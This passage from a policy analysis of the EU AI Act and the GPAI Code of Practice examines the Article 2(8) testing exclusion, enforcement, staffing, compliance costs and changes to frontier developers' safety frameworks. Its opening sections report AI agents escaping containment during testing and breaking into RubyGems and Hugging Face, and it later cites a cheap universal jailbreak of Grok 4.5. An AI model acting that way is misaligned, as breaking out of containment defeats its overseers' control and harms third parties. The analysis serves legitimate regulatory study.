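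This rule is hard to find in the Act. The definition of systemic risk includes impact on the EU market, but nothing in Article 2 ends a test's exclusion when the test affects that market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. But laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have to follow biosafety rules while they work, whereas Article 2(8) expressly excludes AI testing. The comparison is therefore a better argument for amending the Act than for applying it.

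Bloomberg's sources described another approach, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach has more support in the Act's text. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and Recital 115 expects a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". These references to development would have little purpose if events during development could not count.

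The provisions can be reconciled. A company with a systemic-risk model on the EU market has duties for that model, which cover risks that arose during its development and any later development. A laboratory that has never released a model has no such duties. The exclusion would then protect tests of new models with no counterpart on the market, but OpenAI and Anthropic would remain responsible for risk management for the models they sell.

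Much therefore depends on which models were involved. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. But Arnold and Llerena distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the "unreleased" model that took part in the same attack, which suggests that Sol was already available. If Sol was already on the EU market, Article 2(8) would not exempt tests of it. The unreleased model could also count as being on the market if it came from the same pre-training run as a model already sold there, since the Commission treats such versions as one model, but the Court of Justice might reject that broad definition.

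The Code is clearer than the Act about whether the duties apply before a model's release. Signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks along the entire lifecycle, including during development before release, when the sandboxing measures in Appendix 4 also apply. The Commission likewise told Soares that the duties for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

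But neither the Code nor the Commission can widen the Act. A fine under Article 101 requires a breach of the Act itself or a failure to comply with the Commission's requests, so breaching the Code alone is not enough. If Article 2(8) excludes an activity, signing the Code doesn't bring it back under the Act. The Code is still useful as evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted that a responsible provider contains its models during development, so they would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected them to do so.

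Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far these powers reach before a model's release, partly because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. The more defensible reading is that the Commission can use a badly run test of a wholly new model as evidence of how the company manages its other models' risks, but that the test is not in itself a breach.

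### What a penalty could rest on

Timing may be as much of an obstacle as Article 2. The break-ins at RubyGems and Hugging Face happened after providers had to comply with Article 55 but before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI could object that the Commission can't punish it with a fine that wasn't available at the time.

The Commission could, however, act on a company's conduct after 2 August if the company's risk assessment or containment remained inadequate, or if it still hadn't reported an incident that it had to report. It could also fine a company for a misleading answer to the requests of autumn 2026. These grounds are easier to prove than a hacking attack.

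The Commission would also have to show at least negligence. Gori mentions a related problem in EU product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Under a negligence test, regulators have to examine the company's efforts at prevention, including whether earlier incidents should have warned it. For OpenAI, it would matter a great deal how much it knew about the May events when it ran the July test.

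Information requests may not settle such questions, because the companies under suspicion supply the answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups call on the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, and to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, withdrawal and fines. Evaluators with employee-level access could check whether a company's containment works now, but they could reconstruct a test from months earlier only if the company had kept good records.

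Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the EU market would achieve little in these cases, because only the company's own staff are using the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using another. He suggests that regulators clarify which mitigations they could require, such as limits on models' internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems. Such limits would address the danger, but the Commission would first have to carry out an evaluation that raised serious concern about a systemic risk. It would then have to defend its reading of Article 2(8) if the company went to court.

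## What staff do the duties call for, and what is known about hiring?

Both the Commission and the company that built a model need specialists to evaluate it. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum number of staff, but the Code describes the work in enough detail to allow a rough estimate. It covers what evaluators should know and which jobs one executive should not combine.

### Who is responsible inside the company

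Signatories promise in Commitment 8 to define who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the company. Samwald and colleagues divide this responsibility into four functions and describe an example arrangement. A signatory that follows this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, can presume it has met this measure.

| Function | Task | Who does it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
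| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help and check the owners, and conduct risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
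| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate |

Banks divide the work in much the same way. Their business units are responsible for the risks, a separate risk and compliance department (the "second line") monitors them, and internal auditors check both.

The head of research is responsible for the risks because that person can change how the company builds the model. That person usually also wants to release the model, so there is good reason to have a second executive with no product to launch. However, the Code doesn't give the second executive a veto, so a company could adopt the whole arrangement and still let its chief executive overrule the chief risk officer.

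Small companies can manage with fewer people. One board member can take charge of oversight, one executive can handle support and monitoring, and the board can periodically review the process instead of relying on an audit department.

Measure 8.2 requires top management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for managing systemic risks. Computing power matters because evaluators often need the same chips as the teams that train and sell models. The resources must be "appropriate" for the risks, but the Code doesn't specify a share of the budget. Measure 8.3 also requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. One suggested sign is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

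### A rough headcount

Appendix 3.4 lists three indicative qualifications for evaluators:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

None of these is unusually demanding for a specialist. Building a team with both subject knowledge and technical skill is harder, because few virologists can also fine-tune a language model.

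The following illustration uses the four compulsory risks and the Code's example of 20 business days, which includes time to adapt the tests, run them and analyse the results. The team sizes are invented. One team that evaluated the risks in sequence would need 4 × 20 = 80 business days, or 16 weeks. Four teams working in parallel could finish in four weeks. With five people in each team, the work takes

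4 risks × 5 people × 20 days = 400 person-days

Each full assessment therefore takes about 1.8 person-years, at 220 working days a year. The parallel arrangement needs 20 people, but two assessments a year would occupy them for only 40 of their 220 days. They could spend the rest of the year running the lighter evaluations, updating Model Reports and developing better tests. A single team of five would spend 160 days a year on the two assessments and would need expertise in all four risks, which is unrealistic.

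A provider also needs staff for its security team, which must respond to breaches in a "timely and effective manner" (Appendix 4.5). The Code doesn't explicitly require cover at night, but breaches can happen at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness, and keeping two on duty takes about ten. Commitment 9 separately requires adequate resources for incident reporting, and the two-day deadline could fall on a weekend.

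On these assumptions, a provider needs about 30 evaluators and security analysts, plus lawyers, auditors and managers. The engineers who build the safeguards could easily outnumber them all, but the Code gives no basis for estimating how many a company needs. Many companies will already employ some of these people, so they will need to hire fewer to comply with the Act.

### What job advertisements show

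Most public evidence on hiring comes from job advertisements, and most of those that mention the AI Act are for lawyers and compliance managers.

Anthropic's *Regulatory Programs Manager* advertisement, online by July 2025, offered €190,000 to €200,000 for a post in Dublin. The job covered the Act, privacy, content moderation, online safety and copyright. In 2026, the company sought a lawyer to deal with EU regulators and work with its safeguards and security teams (Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, Content & Frontier AI Regulation*).

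The most relevant advertisement is Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* (2026), which a job site dated 12 August, ten days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The officer will build and run a compliance programme for frontier AI rules in the EU and elsewhere, link each internal control to a specific legal duty, and prepare the company for inspections. The post includes some second-line duties and regular reports to the board, so it resembles the Code's support and monitoring function, but is less senior than the executive in the model arrangement. Anthropic offers €200,000 to €255,000 and expects the officer to lead "a small team" as the programme grows.

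OpenAI advertised a similar legal job on 1 September, but in San Francisco. The advert, *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* (2026), lists the AI Act alongside the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

These advertisements show that two providers wanted people to handle the Act, and that Anthropic wanted someone to concentrate on AI regulation. They don't show how many people either company hired, or whether the posts were additional. Anthropic's move from a manager with five areas of law to a dedicated compliance officer looks like an expansion, but it may have divided up an existing job as the company grew. Its August advertisement also mentions American, British and Asian rules, so EU rules weren't the only reason for the post.

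The hiring of red-teamers and safeguards engineers is even harder to link to the Act. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes a Safety Systems team that works on evaluations, safeguards and red-teaming, but the description gives the team's purpose as responsible development and deployment and doesn't mention the Act. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said it had long championed the Code's values. If so, it would probably have employed many of the same safety staff without the Code.

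No provider seems to have published how many people work on its Article 55 duties, or how that number has changed since August 2025. There is therefore no good evidence on whether, or by how much, the Act has increased safety hiring.

### What compliance costs

The estimate closest to Article 55 comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit. It estimates that compliance costs are between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. For an investment of $100 million, that would be between $70,000 and $1.34 million.

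The estimate is based on Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which was stricter than the other proposals then under negotiation. It predates the final Act and the Code, so it can't include the Code's detailed requirements for security or outside testing. The Future Society used the result to argue for stricter rules, which is a reason for some caution, although it describes its assumptions as very conservative.

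Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. At $1 million per person-year, the 1.8 person-years of evaluator time in the staffing illustration would cost $1.8 million for each full assessment. This rough estimate is above the top of The Future Society's range for a $100 million model, but only about 2% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. It excludes computing power, security, the safeguards themselves and the cost of a delayed release. If a company had planned to start selling the model a month earlier, the delay could cost much more than the evaluators' pay.

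Some published estimates are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to 17% of development costs and up to €400,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues and applies the €400,000 to "some types of AI systems". Neither figure is a reliable guide to the cost of Article 55. The 2021 study could not have measured duties that legislators added later. 17% of GPT-4's training cost would be more than $13 million, over seven times the evaluators' pay in the illustration.

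*Red Teaming AI Policy* adds that high costs give companies an incentive to evade the purpose of the rules while technically complying. A larger compliance department doesn't necessarily mean more safety work, because a company can also pay lawyers to argue that a duty doesn't apply.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* treats cost as a secondary problem. It argues that developers will have to automate compliance because AI systems are becoming too large and changeable for people to check by hand at the necessary speed. Automation could reduce the headcount in the illustration, especially for repeated tests and documentation. Someone would still have to decide whether the automated tests measure the right thing, and that decision requires the most expertise.

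### How many people work for the supervisor?

The AI Office had more than 125 employees in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By mid-2026 it had more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If the Office had hired all 35 on time and nobody had left, it would have had about 160.

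*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit in late July. The most recent count for the safety unit is only about 40 people, from a New York Times article of 27 September that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The article also reported that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. If there are about ten companies with systemic-risk models, the unit has roughly four people for each, and those staff also have to write guidance, develop tests and investigate incidents.

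When enforcement began, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people to monitor AI companies. The European Commission expects about 40 openings during 2027, if the budget allows, for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). The two figures may include some of the same posts, so adding them could be misleading. The technical profiles include red-teaming, jailbreaking and the security of model weights, which closely match the duties in Article 55.

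Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to the Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). According to the same article, the present team will probably enforce the Act selectively and rely on complaints.

Recruitment is difficult. The posts that Transformer examined paid between $55,000 and $120,000. The top of that range is about half the minimum salary for Anthropic's compliance officer, although EU staff pay little tax. Applicants must be EU citizens, and the 2027 posts start with one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total. The process takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant about nine months after applications closed, though Mätzler reports that the Office has since filled it.

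The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them in technical roles. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025.

### Do the duties take experts away from research?

People who meet the Code's qualifications for evaluators could often also invent better evaluations. Research may suffer if they spend their time documenting tests and answering the AI Office's questions. This worry is reasonable because suitable people are scarce. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* calls talent "the number one bottleneck" for the regulator, which recruits from the same small group as companies and outside evaluators.

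The opposite view is that legal duties help safety teams get what they need. A team that asks for chips during a busy training run can cite Measure 8.2, and one that needs another week of testing can cite Appendix 3.4. Without the Code, both requests would depend on how much management cares about safety at the time.

For large providers, the second view is more convincing. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford twenty evaluators, and in the illustration the formal assessments take up less than a fifth of their year. Lawyers and compliance officers can do much of the paperwork, as the advertisements suggest. But the view holds only if the company hires more people. If it gives the assessments to five researchers who already have full-time projects, they will lose most of a year's research.

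A single resignation could leave a smaller provider without anyone who understands biological risks. The Code allows smaller providers to ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations, and it encourages all signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Sharing would keep scarce experts from duplicating each other's biology tests, but a flaw in a shared test would affect every company that used it.

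## Have the duties changed developers' robustness work?

EU law has changed what some developers write about the risks of their models. There is much less public evidence that it has made any of them test models more rigorously against attacks or build stronger safeguards. Companies were already doing much of this testing and safeguard work before the duties applied in August 2025, and American laws began to require similar documents a few months later.

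### What a legal effect would look like

A legal minimum should have the largest effect on the providers that do the least robustness work. If it works, weak safeguards should improve faster than strong ones, narrowing the gap between providers.

Documentation duties produce frameworks, changelogs and Model Reports, which are easy to find when companies publish them but don't prove that robustness work changed. A duty to bring in outside testers would affect how many evaluators companies use, how much time those evaluators get and which risks they cover. Outside testing deepened in 2026, but mainly through embedded assessments, which the Code doesn't require.

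The law can also help safety staff get resources. This could be its most important effect, but there would be almost no public evidence of it, because companies don't publish their internal budgets or safety hiring figures.

The law might also keep companies from dropping robustness work. Anthropic argued that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, would keep developers from quietly giving up their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. If a law has this effect, a before-and-after comparison will show no change even though the law made a difference.

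### The Code grew out of company practice

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what companies said they were already doing. For each measure in the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, it collected relevant passages from safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

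They published this comparison on 11 July 2025, three weeks before the duties applied, so compliance with duties in force can't explain the overlap. Anticipation of the duties might explain a little of it, because OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their frameworks that spring, while the Code was being drafted.

A passage can be relevant to a measure but promise much less than the Code requires. For a measure on external evaluators, a company's statement that it may consult outside experts would be such a passage. Stelling, Yang and colleagues did not intend their comparison as a test of legal compliance.

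Most companies would still have work to do even if every measure had firm precedents. For example, if there were twelve companies and ten measures, and exactly five companies followed each measure, every measure would have five precedents. But those 50 cases would average only about four measures per company, leaving the average company with about six to add.

This helps explain how CSET could write, in the same month, that the Code went far beyond current industry practice. CSET cited a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed said they did substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism.

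Companies also influenced lawmakers. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. According to Anthropic, the principles behind these voluntary standards helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (another law on frontier AI) and the EU Code. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also calls company frameworks a foundation for these laws.

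The Code would therefore overlap with company practice even if it had changed nothing. It could still be useful, since a company may start a practice voluntarily and later keep it only because the law requires it.

### What companies changed after July 2025

The four signatories that CSET named as having systemic-risk models have all published new versions or new documents since the Code came out.

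| Company | Main safety document before the Code | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025), Responsible Scaling Policy 3 (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (February 2025) | Versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) |
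| xAI | Draft Risk Management Framework (February 2025) | Final version (August 2025) |

Harmful manipulation is the best test of EU influence, because the Code requires signatories to assess it and SB 53 does not. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic described the framework as covering harmful manipulation too. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary, still did not cover manipulation. Because manipulation appears only in the compliance document, Anthropic probably added it for legal reasons, most likely because of the Code.

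OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as its framework under Californian law and as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. The document addresses all four of the Code's compulsory risks. In an assessment of twelve companies by the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

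OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is thin, however. The document describes three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code requires tiers for all four risks, so either OpenAI has given the AI Office more than it published, or it does not meet this requirement. The law seems to have led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk, but not yet to do much testing for it.

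Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, about ten weeks after the final Code was published. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the addition built on Google's own research into manipulation by generative AI, and did not mention EU law. That explanation may well be true, but Google's later wording suggests its staff had read the EU rules closely. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names neither the Act nor the Code, but its definition of a frontier model includes "significant generality" and "high-impact capabilities", two terms from the Act. Like the Code, it covers a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. It also treats versions from the same foundational training run as one model, as the Commission does.

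Version 3.1 also contains the clearest substantive move towards the Code. Google previously recommended RAND's security level 2 for models that reach its critical thresholds for misuse. It now recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The Code's minimum covers the same two groups. Google can still decide that a lower level is adequate, for instance if competitors protect similar models no better.

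The new documents add little on jailbreaks. Google mentions red-teaming and automated evaluations to test safeguards, but it doesn't list them among the changes in version 3.1, and version 2.0 already provided for red-teaming. OpenAI says it "may" seek outside help, including to stress-test the safeguards of models that approach a new risk tier. The Code is stricter, because it requires outside evaluators unless an exception applies. Anthropic describes internal and external red-teaming for jailbreaks, and rewards for people who find flaws in its classifiers, but presents both as part of its voluntary commitments.

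### Commitments that became weaker

xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code's safety chapter. In August it published the final version of its framework, which was weaker than the draft in several ways, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues show. The draft had committed xAI to letting external red teams test its safeguards. The final version says only that xAI may give outside red teams unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

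Google's version 3.0 was also less precise than version 2.0, which gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a "substantial" acceleration of AI research. Version 3.0 gave no figure. Google also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with a reference to the "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider how much a model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

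In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Unlike xAI and Google, it explained the change at length. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. Anthropic also strengthened its disclosure by starting to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, with some external review. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is more critical, writing that developers have backslid on safety commitments over the past year.

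Neither the duties nor a signature prevented companies from weakening their public commitments, though this doesn't prove that they test less than before. The law may even encourage vague commitments, because precise ones are easier to break. SB 53, which punishes developers that break their own frameworks, took effect only in January 2026, but company lawyers could have prepared for such rules when they revised the frameworks in 2025.

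There is less to compare for other companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not revise their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment. Microsoft had already committed in its framework to re-evaluating models at least every six months, which resembles the Code's rule for updating Model Reports. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Mistral promised to publish a framework, but SaferAI found none. Mistral has signed the Code, so it may have a confidential one.

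Meta, which refused to sign the Code, issued version 1.1 of its framework four days after the final Code was published. The Act may still bind Meta, so Meta is an imperfect example of a company not subject to the duties.

### How independent graders rate the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each area first, and others then checked the results for consistency. Firm promises earned more than statements that a company "may" do something. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while Google scored 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%.

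A company that copied the best passage on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. This supports CSET's view that a common minimum would require real changes.

The scores for safeguards were particularly low. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on checking whether their mitigations remain effective, at 43% each, while six companies scored 10% or less. Hardly any company committed to letting outsiders repeat its stress tests of safeguards, and none promised that external evaluators could report their findings without interference. The Code partly addresses this interference by limiting how long signatories can delay publication by evaluators who test a model after its release.

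These scores cover published promises, not what companies do, and the criteria resemble parts of the Code but don't follow it measure by measure, so the scores don't measure compliance. A signatory's confidential Framework may be much better than its public one. Meta scored one point more than Google, partly because it described its threat scenarios in more detail, but that doesn't show its models are harder to misuse.

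Other graders have begun to compare companies against the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the Code's measures on release decisions and responsibility beside the frameworks of eight companies, including Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The Code can therefore put some pressure on companies that never signed it, though they can ignore a bad grade more easily than a fine.

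Scoring compliance properly would require the Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office. OpenAI documents its risk assessments in these reports and publishes details in the system cards that accompany its major releases. It had published system cards for years before the duties applied. Readers can see from the cards what OpenAI tested, but they usually cannot tell whether it would have run the same tests without the law.

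Comparing signatories with other companies wouldn't solve this problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 66%, although no law required them to keep those promises. Companies that signed early generally did better than those that signed later, perhaps because their practices already fitted the commitments.

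Companies that already test their models well may give up less by signing the Code, so signatories could outperform others even if the Code had no effect.

### Other reasons for the same changes

Anthropic's own policy is a strong alternative explanation for its safeguards. The first version, published in September 2023, tied protective measures to capability levels three months before the political agreement on the AI Act. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, before the duties applied. It says some other companies have since built similar classifiers against biological weapons. At least for biological misuse, the most important safeguards were therefore not a response to enforceable EU duties.

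California's SB 53 explains the timing of Anthropic's compliance framework better than EU law does. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) covered the framework on 19 December, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned "other regulatory requirements" but not EU law.

OpenAI's document addresses both EU and California law. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, figures that also appear in SB 53. Its rules for updating Model Reports follow the Code, including the exception for when a more capable model is due within a month. For most of the text, a reader can't tell which law had more influence.

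New York's RAISE Act adds further duties. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three states with laws that require frontier safety frameworks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the more modest state bills, which mirror industry practice, became law, while the most ambitious ones failed. The American laws and the Code thus draw on the same company policies, so their effects are hard to separate.

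Companies also react to what their models can do and to what goes wrong. OpenAI had good reason to improve the containment of its agents after they broke into Hugging Face, whatever the law required. A company with an unusually capable hacking model might restrict it to vetted users to protect its reputation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The Code lists vetted access as a possible mitigation, but Anthropic presents the restriction as a way to help defenders.

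A single decision can have several causes. Suppose a developer paused the release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It might have done so because the Code requires signatories to hold back models whose risks are unacceptable, because of its own safety policy, or because it was concerned about its reputation. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, which gives American developers another reason to be cautious.

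### Minimum standard, record or paperwork?

The documents give some support to CSET's view that the Code raises the minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI now address manipulation, and Google recommends stronger security. OpenAI has promised to assess its governance framework every year, explain material updates in a public changelog and correct any failures to follow the Code.

But a higher minimum should help most where safeguards are weakest. xAI signed the safety chapter and then published a weaker framework, and FAR.AI later estimated that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost $58. The Commission had no power to impose fines until August 2026, which is a good reason to expect more from the next round of models, but the minimum had not visibly improved xAI's safeguards when FAR.AI tested them.

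The view that the Code records what companies already did fits the leading developers better. OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and says its new governance framework applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026), published two days before enforcement began, says the company has strengthened its approach in line with EU rules. Most of its examples are older practices, such as testing before release, system cards and a network of outside red-teamers. It does not identify a jailbreak test or safeguard added because of the Act.

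A law that only records existing practice can still be useful if it keeps companies from abandoning that practice. How much more it can achieve depends on what counts as state of the art. If the AI Office looked only at what leading providers do, it could not require more than the best of them already did. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that the wider expert community should help set the standard. They propose that a measure should qualify if it is technically feasible, proportionate to its burden and open to independent checks. Providers could then have to use a better red-teaming method from a university even if no company had adopted it.

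The duties may also divert effort into paperwork. Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two frameworks, one for their own safety policy and one for the law. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the second. This separation creates a risk that lawyers refine the legal framework while engineers follow only the safety policy. A GovAI staff member argues in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the separation was unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single document.

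There is no good evidence that the paperwork has reduced testing. Writing things down can improve safety, because a team that has to explain why a safeguard is good enough may notice that it isn't. The paperwork takes time away from testing if the same specialists do both, but companies don't publish how those people divide their time.

The record view therefore explains most of what the leading companies have published, and manipulation is the clearest exception. The evidence that the duties have raised the minimum is still weak. The concern about paperwork is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

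### A comparison that could separate them

The AI Office could learn more by comparing risks that the Code covers with risks that it doesn't, within the same company over the same period. In an invented example, equally skilled testers attack a provider's main model before and after the duties took effect, and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak.

| Type of request | What covers it | Before | After |
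|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The Code and the company's own policy | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Large influence campaigns | The Code only | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Ordinary spam | Neither | 1 hour | 2 hours |

The time needed for spam doubled, which suggests that safeguards improved in general. For influence campaigns it tripled, reaching 1.5 times what the general improvement would explain, and the Code is a likely cause of the difference. The fivefold increase for biological weapons is weaker evidence of the Code's effect, because the company's own policy could account for it.

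Finding this pattern at one company would not be enough, since the company might have improved its defences against influence campaigns because of an election or a scandal. Finding it at several providers would be much stronger evidence. If only the providers with weak safeguards improved, that would support the view that the law raises the minimum. If defences against the Code-only risks improved no faster than defences against spam at any provider, the record view would be more plausible.

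The Act's staggered deadlines allow another comparison, between newer and older models. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, but had to comply at once for newer ones. If a company brings in outside red-teamers for updates to its newer models but not for equally capable updates to an older one, the difference in deadlines is a plausible reason. Comparable updates may be rare, because companies put most of their effort into their newest models.

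To test whether documentation is diverting specialists from attacking models, the AI Office would need to know how many hours they spend on each. An increase in documentation hours and a decrease in attack hours per model would support the critics. If both increased, documentation would be adding to the specialists' work rather than replacing testing. The AI Office can ask providers for these hours, but it would also need figures from before August 2025, which some companies may never have recorded.
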